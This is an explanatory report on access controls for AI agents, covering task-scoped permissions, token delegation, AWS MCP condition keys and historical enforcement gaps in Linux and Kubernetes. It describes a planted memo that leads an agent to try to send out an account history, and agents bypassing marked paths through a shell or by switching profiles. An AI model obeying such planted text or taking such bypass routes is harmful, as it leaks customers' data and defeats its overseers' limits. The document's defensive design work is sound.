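Kairos and Progent check actions as agents attempt them. The Agent Access Model, which Silverlock published for Cloudflare in August 2026, is meant to reduce the number of actions that need checking. According to Silverlock, controls built for people fail unnoticed when companies apply them to agents. Limits set for human speed may react only after an agent has read a table and posted it elsewhere. When an agent calls a tool that calls another agent, the identity of the person who requested the work can be lost.

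The access model sets permissions separately for each task. Someone defines a template once, for example allowing reconciliation to read three tables and post to one channel. At the start of each run, an access engine limits the template to permissions that both the person behind the task and the agent service have. Nothing can expand those permissions while the task runs. The agent's credential expires with the task and works only with a key held by the harness, the program that executes the AI model's tool calls. The harness checks each call, and a separate network control limits where the agent can connect, so a bug in one need not disable the other.

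The Trust Ratchet is the most distinctive part. The company lists protected events in advance, such as reading a ledger, along with the capabilities the task loses when they happen. This resembles Schneider's two-state monitor but allows finer restrictions. For example, it can block sends to outside destinations and keep one internal channel open, rather than forbid every send. Even a person can't restore lost capabilities during the task, so work that needs them has to start as a new task.

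When processes run in parallel, one might send data while another is still reading. The harness therefore withholds the protected data until every enforcement point has confirmed the new restrictions.

Silverlock illustrates this with a nightly job that compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers. The ceiling covers the processor's report service, both ledgers, an operation for contacting vendor support, and one structured message to the finance team. When the agent fetches the report, which counts as protected, the harness withholds it from the model until the ratchet has removed access to the processor and to vendor support.

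The agent then reads the ledgers. A memo in one of them contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case, and the agent tries to follow it. The original ceiling allowed contact with support, but the ratchet no longer does, so the harness blocks the attempt. The network also blocks a direct connection to the same destination.

For the message to the finance team, a trusted component checks and stores the result, gives the model an identifier for it, and posts the stored version to a fixed channel. The format allows a status and numeric totals but no free text, which could hide an account history.

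The job suits the design because the agent never has to write freely to an outsider after it reads protected data, as Ana's agent does. Her company could still write a template that, once the agent opens one customer's record, blocks it from opening any other record or writing to anyone except that customer. Planted text could then no longer get the agent to send the customer's history to a stranger, though an impostor who had opened the ticket in the customer's name would still receive it.

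Some templates will turn out too broad or too narrow, so the model includes a log of what each task did and a review that proposes changes. A person must approve these changes, and they apply only to later tasks. Silverlock warns against widening a template just because the system keeps refusing something, since an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine. Asking people to approve every step is also risky, because it trains them to click without reading.

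Silverlock reports no measurements of attacks stopped or tasks lost, and acknowledges that data can still leak through an approved destination that has been compromised or a path outside the checks. The model also doesn't cover agents that serve several people at once. If Alice may see revenue figures and Bob may not, an agent in their shared channel could leak them to Bob by reusing an answer prepared for Alice. Silverlock does not claim that anyone can build a complete solution to this problem today.

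### What the controls assume

Zhou and Zhang sort agent access controls into four families and identify what each depends on.

| Family | What it does | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Policy specification | Turns a task or a company's rules into restrictions | The restrictions match what people meant, and the context behind them is trustworthy |
| Identity and delegation | Ties permissions to who is acting for whom | Identities are genuine, services interpret the grant correctly, and revocation works |
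| Action and resource enforcement, such as Progent | Checks tool calls and access to resources | The check covers the relevant routes, and its account of what each tool does is accurate |
| Information-flow control, such as FIDES | Follows data after the agent reads it | Labels are accurate, and the rules for releasing data are sound |

Restrictions can also get lost between one control and the next. In the survey's example, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The policy records this correctly, but the credential for the mail service carries only a general permission to send mail. The service would therefore accept the credential and deliver the summary to Bob as well.

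The survey also describes a problem that is harder to catch by checking individual permissions. If Ana's agent issues a $120 refund and the request times out, the refund may still have gone through. Conventional software can retry with the same identifier, which lets a payment service recognize the duplicate. An agent may instead make a new plan, switch tools or split the amount, and the customer ends up with $240. Each refund passes the permission check because it is within Ana's $500 limit. Preventing this requires a record of what the task has already used, including requests whose outcome is still unknown.

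### The cost of extra code

All this adds code that someone can get wrong. If the company adds ten rules for agents to its existing 40, and each rule has a 99% chance of being correct, the chance that all of them are correct falls from 67% to about 60%.

How much that matters depends on where the new rules go. Schneider showed that when several monitors work in tandem, they enforce everything that each would enforce alone. So if the ten new rules run before the shared check and all fail to block anything, Ana's agent can still do only what the shared check allows. That protection disappears if the new rules replace the existing ones on a separate path.

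The new rules can go inside the shared check. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) shows how to do this in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines. The Kubernetes API server already checks requests from people and programs, and a short policy added there bars agents' accounts from deleting workloads, scaling them to zero or changing certain protected areas. The rules still apply if an agent bypasses its gateway and calls the server directly with a stolen token. The paper gives no test results, but its design lets a company set rules for agents without building a separate path for them.

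Some controls don't fit in the enforcement layer that human users pass through. A customer database has no record of what else an agent has read, so tracking data across systems requires a component that does. Such components may also have powers of their own. In Podala Narasimha's design, the tool servers hold the credentials for the cluster, and Kairos decrypts the agent's network traffic to inspect it. A flaw in either could expose more than a failure to refuse a request would, so the company has to keep these components small and protect them as it would any reference monitor.

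An extra check also becomes harmful when a company loosens other controls because of it. If Ana's company let the agent read all 200,000 records because it assumed labels or a ratchet would contain any damage, a mistake in that one control could expose all of them.

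## The case for a shared check with reduced authority for agents

A company can send people and agents through the same enforcement layer and still give an agent less authority than the person it works for. Suppose Ana's agent requests a record from the customer database. The request identifies both Ana and the agent. The database checks it against the usual rules for Ana and an additional limit for the agent, and allows only what both permit.

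People who favour this arrangement agree that a company should write each rule once and change it in one place, which is the main argument for a single path. They also accept that an agent may do things with Ana's permissions that Ana never would. They would therefore write the agent's limits as permissions in the system that already holds everyone else's, rather than rely on a separate monitor around the agent.

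### A name for an agent acting for someone

To have rules for Ana's agent, the database needs a way to refer to it. Identifying the agent as Ana would give it all of her access. Identifying it only as "the agent" wouldn't show whose customers it should have access to, because the same agent works for the whole support team and each member has different customers.

*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) deals with this problem in networks of computers. It distinguishes simple principals, such as a named person or a communication channel, from compound principals, which can express delegated authority, as in "Agent for Ana", or an adopted role, as in "Ana as support worker".

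Their theory connects principals through a relation called "speaks for". If A speaks for B, the system may treat any statement from A as though B had made it. Once Ana has logged in, for example, her browser's connection speaks for her, so the database treats requests on that connection as hers. Her agent's requests instead count as coming from Agent for Ana, a principal that exists only because Ana delegated something. Since the agent doesn't speak for Ana, the database can have different rules for its requests.

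Two years later, *Authentication in the Taos Operating System* (Wobber, Abadi and colleagues, 1994) described a working system built on the theory. Programs reached its security services through one narrow interface, which handled roles and delegations as well as ordinary identities. So the idea of one check that identifies who is acting for whom is much older than AI agents. But the theory supplies only the name, and the owner of the data has to decide how much Agent for Ana may do.

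### Three limits on one request

The usual proposal is to allow an action only if the user's permissions, the agent's permissions and the task's permissions all include it:

effective authority = user ∩ agent ∩ task

*Overlaying Governance* requires the first two parts. Each time an agent requests an action, the request has to pass a check against both the agent's own identity and the authority delegated to it. If Ana loses access to a customer at noon, her agent should lose it then too. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes the third part, a task grant, which delegates some of the user's authority to an agent under stated conditions and within the organization's policy.

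For Ana's ticket, the choices look like this:

| Authority the agent uses | Records it can read | Refunds it can issue |
|---|---|---|
| The service account's | 200,000 | Whatever the account allows |
| Ana's | 5,000 | Up to $500 |
| Ana's, limited by a read-only agent role | 5,000 | None |
| Ana's, limited by the same role and a task grant for one customer | 1 | None |

Ana's permissions block access to 195,000 records. The agent role blocks refunds but no records, because an agent that serves the whole team must be able to read any customer's record. The task grant blocks access to another 4,999 records. A company that stops at the third row keeps the agent from issuing refunds, but a planted instruction could still make the agent read the records of all of Ana's customers.

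The agent's permissions are an intersection, so adding a limit can never expand them. If an administrator mistakenly gives the agent role permission to delete records, Ana's agent still can't delete any, because Ana can't. If someone assigns Ana a ticket from a customer outside her 5,000, neither she nor the agent can access that customer's records.

But the three limits don't back each other up against every mistake. Ana and the agent role are both allowed to read all 5,000 records, so only the task grant stops the agent from opening the wrong customer's record. If the grant names the wrong customer, the other two limits won't prevent the error.

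The rule is also more likely to block legitimate work, since an action fails if any of the three lists omits it. If each list has an independent 99% chance of including an action the agent needs, the agent can perform it about 97% of the time. In the last row of the table, the agent can't issue a refund even if the customer is owed one, so Ana has to do it by hand. The company could relax this by letting the agent role refund up to $50. For amounts, the intersection is the lowest limit, so if Ana may refund up to $500, the role up to $50 and the task up to $120, the agent may refund up to $50.

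When an agent answers several people in one channel, its access should be limited further, to what all of them are allowed to see. Cloudflare's model leaves this case open. If Ana and a colleague share an agent in a channel and have 800 customers in common, the agent should read only those 800 customers' records. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (October 2025), the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for digital identity, reports that no widely used protocol supports this.

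Permission to read data also doesn't settle what an agent may do with it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* calls for a separate decision at each boundary the data crosses. Reading a record requires access to the source, sending its contents to an outside processing service requires permission to disclose them, and asking another agent to review a draft requires permission to share it. A grant that lets Ana's agent read one record is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies where the agent may send that record.

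### Recording the agent in a token

For the database to apply these limits, it has to learn who is acting for whom. OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, a standard from 2020 also known as RFC 8693, provides a way to do this. The agent presents Ana's token and its own to the company's authorization server and receives a new token in return. The relevant parts might look like this:

```
{
  "sub": "ana",
  "act": { "sub": "support-agent" },
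  "aud": "customer-database",
  "scope": "customers.read"
}
```

The first line names Ana, whose authority is being used, and the "act" line names the agent using it. The other two lines specify which service should accept the token and what kind of access it gives. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* recommends that tokens with both identities replace impersonation, in which an agent uses a person's credentials and the service can't tell the two apart. With both identities, a log can record who authorized an action and which agent performed it.

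Naming the agent in the token doesn't reduce its authority. The token above rules out refunds because the authorization server limited its scope to reading. If the scope had included refunds, a database that checked only the "sub" line would have let the agent issue them up to Ana's full $500. To set a lower limit for agents, either the authorization server or the database has to take the agent's name into account.

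Token exchange also covers chains of agents. If Ana's agent hands part of the work to another agent, the new token lists the second agent as the current actor and the first in a nested entry. Under the standard, a service must base its decision on the current actor and treat earlier ones only as history. Recording the chain therefore doesn't ensure that authority narrows along it, so the authorization server has to narrow it each time it issues a token.

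With some capability formats, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, whoever holds a token can make a more restricted version without contacting the issuer. This saves a round trip to a central server but makes access harder to withdraw. If Ana cancels her agent's access, there is no obvious way to cancel restricted copies the agent has already passed on. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* suggests limiting how many times an agent can use a credential, to cap the possible damage even if the cancellation arrives late.

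According to the same paper, existing OAuth standards work well when an agent operates inside one organization while the user waits. Ana's ticket fits this description. Her company has one identity provider and one set of policies, and its administrators can manage consent centrally. The standards have more trouble in other situations:

- An agent that sets up accounts and equipment for a new employee may work for weeks, long after a token tied to someone's login session has expired. It needs a lasting identity of its own, which is also a more valuable thing to steal.
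- A financial adviser's agent may need data from a bank, an investment platform and a credit agency, and no single identity provider covers all three.
- An agent that clicks through a website bypasses the controls on the API entirely, and the site can hardly distinguish it from the user.
- An MCP server has to log in to the service behind it, and developers often write their own code for this step because the protocol doesn't fully standardize it.

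Even in the easy case, an ordinary OAuth scope is too coarse to express a task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a scope such as "files.read" doesn't specify the purpose of the task, which documents it involves, who may receive them, how many calls the agent may make, or that access should end with the task. The scope in Ana's token has the same gaps, so with that token alone the agent could read 5,000 records. These gaps can lead to what the paper calls "authority drift", in which the permission in effect at a tool becomes broader, harder to attribute or longer-lasting than the one granted at the start. Ana's company could prevent this by having the database look up the ticket number and allow only that customer's record, but it would have to add that rule itself.

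### How AWS changed its check

In late 2025, AWS released previews of four MCP servers that it runs for customers. An agent using the main one needed permission to invoke the server as well as permission for the underlying operation. In March 2026, AWS announced that it would drop the first requirement. The server still authenticates the caller, then marks the request and forwards it to the service that holds the resource, which decides under the customer's existing policies. Since a single tool on the main server can call more than 15,000 operations, a full second set of rules for agents would have been very large.

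The marks are condition keys, which are facts about a request that a policy can test. One, `aws:ViaAWSMCPService`, is true if the request came through an MCP server that AWS manages. The other, `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP`, contains the server's name.

AWS illustrates their use with a policy for S3, its storage service, which keeps files as objects in containers called buckets. The first part of the policy allows the caller to read objects and list the contents of buckets. The second part blocks the caller from deleting objects or buckets if `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is true.

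Suppose another policy also lets a developer delete objects, since this one grants only reading and listing. If she deletes an object herself in AWS's web console, the request carries no mark, so the refusal doesn't apply and S3 deletes the object. If she asks her agent to delete it through the managed server, the request has the same identity and permissions, but the mark is true, so the refusal overrides her permission and S3 doesn't delete the object.

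The agent therefore has all of the developer's permissions except those two kinds of deletion. A list of exceptions covers only the operations its author thought to include, and AWS expects its server to support new operations within days of their launch. If one of them offers a new way to destroy data, the rule won't block it. A company can be stricter and make all access through the server read-only, while its staff remain free to make changes.

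Conditions for agents also make shared rules harder to write. AWS's announcement includes a policy for EKS, its Kubernetes service, that refuses any call whose MCP server name isn't the EKS server's. When a person calls EKS directly, the request contains no server name, and AWS's policy language treats a missing value as "not equal". A customer who copied the rule to restrict agents would lock out staff too. Staff would probably notice quickly, because they would lose access to systems they use every day. An AWS guide to access patterns for agents adds a condition that limits the refusal to calls made through a managed server.

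The opposite mistake, giving an agent access it shouldn't have, is easier to miss because the agent is unlikely to report it, as Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for refusing by default would predict. The change of model created an opportunity for this mistake. A customer might have kept agents out with a rule that refused the old permission to invoke the server. That permission no longer has any effect, so the rule no longer blocks anything. AWS's troubleshooting documentation tells customers to rewrite such rules with the new key.

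The marks identify the server that forwarded a call, not the agent that made it, so two agents on the same server get the same treatment. AWS also supports signing agents in through OAuth, which lets customers be more selective. The person signing in needs two extra permissions, but the agent gets no access beyond what that person already has. AWS logs the application, and each later call carries the identifier of the sign-in session. After someone cancels an agent's session, its current token can keep working for up to an hour. AWS advises customers who need to stop the agent at once to add a rule that refuses all requests from that session.

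### Session policies

AWS can also reduce an agent's authority through credentials instead of marks. A company that writes its own agent gives it a role that sets its maximum permissions. Before each tool call, the agent requests temporary credentials and attaches a session policy. The credentials allow only what both the role and the session policy allow, so the policy can remove permissions but not add them. In AWS's example, an agent with a broader role gets an hour of read-only access.

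A permission boundary also sets maximum permissions, but an administrator attaches it to the role itself. That suits a role made for agents, but if a developer also uses the role, the boundary restricts the developer as much as the agent. This is one reason AWS offers the marks.

On its own, each technique covers only two of the three limits. The managed servers leave out the task, and session policies leave out the user. If Ana's company relied on session policies, the agent's role would allow access to all 200,000 records and the session policy would cut this to one, but nothing would confirm that the one customer was among Ana's 5,000. To apply Ana's permissions as well, the company could run its own MCP server that turns her OAuth token into a suitably limited role, but its developers would have to build and maintain this.

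### Requests that lose the mark

Coding agents usually have a shell as well as MCP tools. If the managed server blocks a deletion, the agent can still run the AWS command-line tool with the developer's credentials, and that request goes straight to S3 with nothing to mark it as an agent's. As AWS puts it, "The agent has two paths to the same AWS API," and the block covers only one of them. If the developer's role lacks permission to delete objects, both paths fail.

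AWS therefore recommends narrower roles for agents, and suggests removing shell access from agents that can do their work through MCP servers. Its managed MCP server includes a tool that partly replaces the shell by running short Python scripts on AWS's servers. The scripts have the user's permissions but can't reach the network or the developer's machine.

MCP servers that customers run themselves don't add the marks, so the customer has to change the server's code to attach a tag when it requests credentials, and then write policies that test for the tag. Callers can't forge the marks that AWS adds on its own servers, but the code that requests credentials on a customer's server also chooses the tag, so the customer has to trust that nobody has modified that code.

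In both cases, the rule treats a request as a person's unless it is marked as an agent's, so an agent gains a person's authority whenever the mark is lost. A separate role for the agent fails more safely, because the limit is attached to the credential and applies wherever the agent uses it.

Reducing an agent's authority helps only if the agent has no more powerful credential available. In June 2026, AWS (2026) announced that agents could use a different profile, and so a different role, for each command. This lets a developer investigate a problem across test and production systems in one conversation. The agent chooses the profile, which weakens AWS's claim that specifying one in every request removes the risk of commands reaching the wrong account. If the developer has set up a read-only profile and an administrator profile, the agent can use either, so it has the combined permissions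 of both over the conversation. Which profiles the developer exposes then matters more than the limits on any one of them. AWS doesn't support switching profiles this way for agents that sign in through OAuth.

Marks can also get lost between services. When someone downloads an encrypted object, S3 has to call AWS's key service to decrypt it. AWS's *Forward access sessions* explains that S3 passes along the caller's identity and the key service checks that caller's permissions again, so the caller needs access to both the object and the key. AWS has older condition keys that list the services a request has passed through, but it documents the MCP marks only for the request that the MCP server itself makes to another service. It doesn't promise that the second service will pass them to a third.

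An agent might, for example, use CloudFormation, which creates and removes whole groups of resources, to remove a group that includes a storage bucket. The rule against deleting buckets would stop this only if the mark reached S3. If CloudFormation acts with the developer's permissions, S3 still checks those. If it acts under its own role, S3 checks that role's permissions instead, and even the older keys are absent. A company that depends on the S3 rule should test such routes or forbid agents from making the request to CloudFormation.

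### Who writes the task grant

The task grant cut the number of records Ana's agent could read from 5,000 to one, so much depends on who writes it. Ana could write the grant herself, since she knows what the ticket is about. But she would have to write one for every ticket, and other jobs need far more decisions. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* gives the example of an analyst who tells an agent to reallocate an advertising budget, which might lead to hundreds of calls within seconds, far too many to approve one by one.

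*Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes that a component of the agent draft the grant, which names the agent, the user and the task, and specifies the permissions and how long they last. The component then checks the owner's identity with a biometric test and signs the draft with the owner's key. The signature is good evidence that the owner was present, but not that the permissions fit the task. If the agent reads the ticket before the grant is drafted, text planted in the ticket could influence the draft, as it could with Progent's policies.

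*Identity Management for Agentic AI* suggests that the user approve an instruction in plain language, which an AI system helps translate into precise permissions. Ordinary software then enforces those permissions, so the agent stays within them even if it later misunderstands the instruction. The translation can still be wrong. "Sort out this customer's account" might be translated into permission to read the record or to change it, and Ana would have approved the sentence without seeing which.

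For a support ticket, no model is needed to decide what the grant should cover. The ticketing system already records which customer opened the ticket, so it can issue a grant for that customer when Ana assigns the job to the agent. Nothing the customer writes in the message can change that field. Cloudflare's task templates take a similar approach to recurring jobs. This approach works less well for open questions. If Ana's manager asks an agent why refunds rose last month, nobody can list the necessary records in advance.

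Agents that pass work on to other agents have to write grants too. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) says an agent should pass on only the access the smaller task requires. If Ana's agent asks another agent to translate the customer's message, the grant should cover the message but not the account record. The paper adds that an agent may be good at its own job but poor at judging whether another agent is competent or trustworthy. A company could restrict which permissions the agent may hand over, or require an independent verifier to approve the transfer.

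Some grants will turn out too narrow. The customer might ask about a charge on a spouse's account, which the grant doesn't include. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* separates the original grant from an approval, in which the user or a designated reviewer confirms a sensitive operation or expands the grant. If the spouse is also one of Ana's customers, Ana can approve the second record and the agent can then read both. If she carelessly approves access to every customer, the agent can read 5,000 records, but it still can't issue refunds or open the other 195,000.

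## How operating systems and servers missed paths that needed a check

AWS's marks on agents' requests are missing when an agent uses a shell instead of the managed server. Operating systems had similar gaps long before AI agents. Anderson required in 1972 that a system always invoke its check, but developers kept adding new ways to reach files and devices, and some of those paths skipped the check. These mistakes are best documented in Linux, because its code is public and researchers have searched it systematically.

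### Unchecked paths in Linux

Linux Security Modules (LSM) is a framework for adding access rules to the Linux kernel. Kernel developers place calls, named hooks, just before sensitive operations such as opening a file. Each hook calls the installed security module, such as SELinux, which allows or refuses the operation. The same hooks apply to every program on the machine, so LSM is a shared enforcement layer. But developers placed the hooks by hand at many points in a very large codebase, and a single omission leaves an operation unchecked.

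Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger (2002), in *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement*, used types to look for missing hooks. Programming languages use types to stop a programmer from, say, supplying text where a function needs a number. They added two types to the kernel's code, "unchecked" and "checked". Every file, socket or other protected object starts as unchecked and becomes checked when it passes a hook. Any function that reads or changes a protected object must receive a checked one. If some route through the code can bring an unchecked object to such a function, the analysis reports a type error without running the kernel.

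Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger applied this analysis to four parts of Linux 2.4.9 and got 524 type errors, most of them false alarms. Many came from functions that only count an object's users or prepare a new object for use, which need no permission. Excluding those functions left 126 errors. The researchers found only a couple of exploitable errors and were surprised to find so few.

One of these flaws was in file locking, which lets a program reserve a file so that other programs don't change it at the same time. A program refers to an open file by a number. The kernel looked up the file by its number and checked whether the program could lock it, but then passed the number instead of the file to the locking function, which looked up the file again. If the number referred to a different file by then, the kernel locked a file that no hook had checked. Linux without LSM didn't have this flaw,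 because its own validation came after the second lookup. Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger posted a patch, and later kernels included the fix.

Testing with ordinary programs would probably not have revealed this, since they would not normally change what the number refers to at that moment. Counting hooks would not have revealed it either, because the path had a hook.

Whether other missing checks were errors depended on what the rule was supposed to be. A hook checked each ordinary read of a file, but a program that had mapped the file into its memory could keep reading it after the file's permissions changed. The LSM developers replied that checking every read was optional, and documented the exception. The kernel also skipped some checks on its own work. When it saved a crashed program's memory to a file, it checked permission to create the file but did not check the writes that followed.

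*PeX* (Zhang, Shen et al., 2019) searched a much larger kernel, Linux 4.18.5, which has almost 16 million lines of code with nearly every option turned on. No document lists which check each operation needs, so the tool infers it. If a check always precedes an operation in one part of the code, PeX infers that the operation may need that check. It then looks for other paths to the operation that lack the check. The search produced about 2,000 groups of warnings. After reviewing them by hand, the researchers reported 36 errors to the kernel's developers, who confirmed 14.

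| Type of error | Reported | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing check | 30 | 11 |
| Inconsistent checks on different routes | 3 | 1 |
| Redundant check | 3 | 2 |

Four of the 11 confirmed omissions were in eCryptfs, a file system that encrypts files and stores them through another file system. It gave programs a second way to change or list a file's extra attributes, without the permission checks that the ordinary way included.

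Another omission involved symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. When a program reads a link in the usual way, a hook checks whether it may do so. The XFS file system also let programs read links through a general-purpose call for sending commands to files and devices. That call had its own hook, but SELinux keeps separate rules for reading links and for sending commands. A program with permission only to send commands could therefore read links even where SELinux's rules barred it from reading them.

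The XFS route required administrator privileges, but kernel developers disagreed about whether that was enough. Zhang, Shen and colleagues sided with those who wanted to add the missing hook, because LSM is supposed to limit the damage even when an attacker controls an administrator's program. They had the better argument, since a strict check on a new path doesn't replace the old one if the two enforce different rules.

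Developers did not act on the other 22 reports, sometimes because they thought nobody could exploit the problem. In two cases, they said the hooks applied only to loading firmware and parts of the kernel, although the hooks' names suggested they covered any file. The researchers found no document stating this limit, and they found another part of the kernel using the same hooks for other files. A company that adds a tool server for agents may have the same difficulty. If nobody has written down which rules protect a customer record, its developers can't easily tell whether the new path enforces all of them.

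### Wrappers in front of the kernel

Some security products put their checks in front of the kernel to avoid changing its code. A system call wrapper intercepts each request a program makes to the kernel, examines it, and passes it on or refuses it. Wrappers seem to meet Anderson's three requirements, since they run in the kernel's protected memory, intercept every call and are fairly small.

*Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (Watson, 2007) showed that this resemblance was misleading. A system call contains short values, such as a process number, and the wrapper and the kernel use the same copy. Longer values, such as a file name or a network address, stay in the program's memory, and the call gives only their location. The wrapper copies the value and checks it, and the kernel later makes its own copy and acts on that. Another part of the program can change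 the original between the two copies, so the wrapper may approve one file name while the kernel opens a different file.

The same gap can make a log false, because a wrapper that records commands may copy a harmless one while the kernel runs another. Some wrappers also replace a value with a safer one, but a program could change it back before the kernel reads it.

Watson got past protections in all three wrapper systems he tested. One of them, the Generic Software Wrappers Toolkit, came with 23 wrappers that could run on Unix, and 16 had at least one flaw of this kind. Wrappers that relied only on which system call the program had made, or on the kernel's record of the program's privileges, were safe because the program couldn't alter those facts between the check and the action.

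Attempts to repair wrappers from the outside had drawbacks. One system made the relevant memory read-only during each call, but this could disrupt legitimate programs that kept other data there, and the implementation had gaps. Keeping a protected copy for both the wrapper and the kernel required changes to the kernel's copying routines and slowed the kernel down. Another design delivers the whole request in one message, so the wrapper and the kernel have the same values. Even then, a file name can be made to refer to a different file after the wrapper approves it.

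A check at the resource can avoid both problems. By the time a request gets there, the kernel has identified the particular file from its name. It can lock its internal record of that file, check permission, and act before releasing the lock, so the check and the action apply to the same file. Watson cautioned that this lets developers prevent such races but doesn't ensure that they will. In the file-locking flaw from 2002, for example, the check was inside the kernel, but the code still looked up the file twice.

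Suppose a gateway at Ana's company approves her agent's request for "the customer on this ticket", then passes the ticket number to the database. If someone reassigns the ticket to another customer before the database looks it up, the agent gets a record the gateway never checked. The database would avoid this by looking up the ticket once and checking the record it is about to return.

### io_uring and the tools that watched system calls

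A program normally makes a separate system call for each operation. In 2019, Linux 5.1 introduced a faster interface called io_uring, in which the program and the kernel share two queues in memory, one for requests and one for results (The Hacker News, 2025). The program can add a request to the queue without making the usual system call. The interface now supports 61 operations, many of them on files and networks, according to InfoQ's *Linux Security Tools Bypassed by io_uring Rootkit Technique, ARMO Research Reveals*.

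Many security tools detect attacks by watching system calls. *io_uring Is Back, This Time as a Rootkit* (Schendel, 2025) describes a demonstration program from the security company ARMO that works through io_uring instead. Falco, a widely used open-source monitoring tool, detected none of the program's activity. Microsoft Defender for Linux missed most of it, although its file-change tracking did respond. Tetragon could detect it only if users had written suitable policies.

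Schneier on Security's *New Linux Rootkit* (2025) called the announcement self-serving, since ARMO has its own security product to promote. InfoQ reported, however, that Falco's maintainers acknowledged the problem ARMO found and began work on a version that uses LSM hooks.

These tools watch for suspicious activity, while the kernel controls what a program may do, and its controls were much less affected by the change. Kernel developers had discussed this in 2021, when Paul Moore proposed adding io_uring to the kernel's audit log. Metzmacher (2021), in *[RFC PATCH 2/9] audit,io_uring,io-wq*, asked why that needed special treatment. The network operations Metzmacher had examined already went through the same security hooks as the matching system calls, and opening a file through io_uring used the same internal function as an ordinary open.

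Briggs (2021) answered that the queue had bypassed the system call. Axboe (2021), who maintains io_uring, replied that the queue was "just the delivery mechanism". Both were partly right, because a hook attached to a file or socket applies however the request arrives, but the audit log recorded activity as programs entered and left system calls. Moore warned that leaving io_uring out would leave a serious "blind spot" in the log. The eventual change, the Linux kernel's *audit,io_uring,io-wq*, added separate records for io_uring. It also let developers exempt individual operations, with a warning to take great care that none of them mattered for security.

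Hooks at the object didn't cover everything, because io_uring also let programs do new things. One was submitting requests under a different set of credentials, for which Moore, in *[RFC PATCH 7/9] lsm,io_uring*, proposed new hooks. In 2022, developers added a type of request that passes commands directly to other parts of the kernel, such as device drivers, and released it with no LSM hook. In an exchange with Schaufler (2022), in *[PATCH] lsm,io_uring*, Axboe agreed that the hook should have been there from the start. He hadn't noticed the omission, and said he paid little attention to LSM because nobody he knew used it, though Schaufler pointed out that every Android device does.

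Chamberlain (2022) had raised the missing hook as a priority, but wrote that some things in development get put off for "eventually". The Linux kernel change *lsm,io_uring* added the hook in August 2022.

A hook also helps only if a security module uses it. In June 2026, the maintainers of Landlock, a Linux feature that lets programs restrict themselves, received a report that one of its limits on device commands didn't apply through io_uring. Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, replied that Landlock had no hooks for io_uring because it didn't need them. A month later, a similar report arrived, found with the help of AI. Salaün wrote "This is not a bypass" and pointed to Landlock's description of the threats it covers. As with XFS, the dispute was about what the rule was supposed to cover. Salaün also planned to make the documentation clearer, partly so that AI systems would take the limits into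 account.

### A Kubernetes connection that stayed open

In Kubernetes, the API server checks requests from people and programs and passes some of those it approves to other servers, which carry them out. Teleport's *CVE in the heart of Kubernetes apiserver* explains that the API server identifies itself to these servers with a certificate. They verify the certificate and rely on the API server to have already checked the user.

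Some administrative tasks, such as running a live command session on a remote machine, need a connection that stays open in both directions. The Kubernetes API server checks the user's request, asks the server behind it to switch to such a connection, and then relays whatever the two sides send. In 2018, developers disclosed a flaw in this process, CVE-2018-1002105. According to Red Hat, which sells a version of Kubernetes, the API server left the connection open even when the server behind it answered with an error.

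Anything the user sent afterwards went straight to the backend server. *CVE-2018-1002105 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, explains that these requests carried the API server's own credentials. According to the Kubernetes project's notice, as quoted by Gentoo, the user needed permission to open the connection but could then send arbitrary requests over it. Red Hat (2018) described the result in its own product as administrator-level access to any API that an extension server provided.

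This was a confused deputy, because the API server used its authority on behalf of a user who lacked it. It was also a failure of complete mediation, because a decision about one request covered every later request on the same connection. The backend server could not detect the mistake, since the later requests looked like the API server's own. If each request had carried the user's identity and the backend server had checked it, the user could have done only what they were already allowed to do. AWS's storage and key services work roughly this way when one calls the other for a customer.

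An agent's tool server can be in the same position as the Kubernetes API server. If the tool server checks Ana once when she starts a session, then sends every later request under its own service account, the database relies on it never to mix up its sessions.

### Where the new part went

In eCryptfs, XFS and io_uring's pass-through commands, developers added a new path and left out a check that the older paths had. The fix was to connect the new path to the existing check, and in several of these cases the developers agreed that they should. These cases support the claim that additional paths escape enforcement. A tool server that directly reads the customer database at Ana's company could miss a rule in the same way.

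The wrappers and monitoring tools failed for a different reason. Developers added a new check away from the resource, and programs could change a request after the check or reach the kernel by another route. A program that got past a wrapper still faced the kernel's ordinary permissions, so the damage depended on how much those permissions allowed.

Sysjail, one of the systems that Watson defeated, was supposed to confine programs running as root, the administrator account. The kernel's ordinary file permissions don't restrict root, so little else restricted a program once it got past Sysjail. Ana's company would be similarly exposed if it relied on a gateway alone to confine a service account that can read all 200,000 records.

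The wrappers' weakness came from where the check sat, and it would affect a gateway for people just as much, so it isn't evidence against separate rules for agents. The Kubernetes API server was a shared check for everyone, and it failed partly because the servers behind it did no checking of their own. A company can avoid this weakness by putting its rules for agents inside the database's own check.

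Controls that follow data from one system to another can't all be placed there. They can reduce the problem by forwarding the exact request they checked, with the customer's number and the recipient's address already filled in, so that nothing has to be looked up again. They also have to cover every route out, which the tools that watched only system calls failed to do.

### What a list of known failures can prove

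Researchers and vendors published these cases because a check had missed something, so the cases can't show how often new paths escape enforcement, or whether a company with one shared check has fewer breaches than one with three separate checks. Answering these questions would require a count of the paths that developers added correctly, which nobody reports.

PeX's totals are also biased because the tool compares routes to the same operation, so it can find a missing check only if some other route has one. It would miss an operation that no route checks, or a rule that is wrong everywhere. Its 11 confirmed omissions show that developers forget checks on particular routes, but a tool built to find faulty shared rules might have found just as many of those.

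Shared checks also had serious flaws. The 2002 file-locking flaw was in LSM, and the Kubernetes flaw was in the one server that was supposed to check everybody. When a shared check fails, it fails for all its users. Coldwater notes in *Crafty Requests* that the Kubernetes flaw affected every version until the fix. However, a single repair to a shared check protects everyone who installs it.

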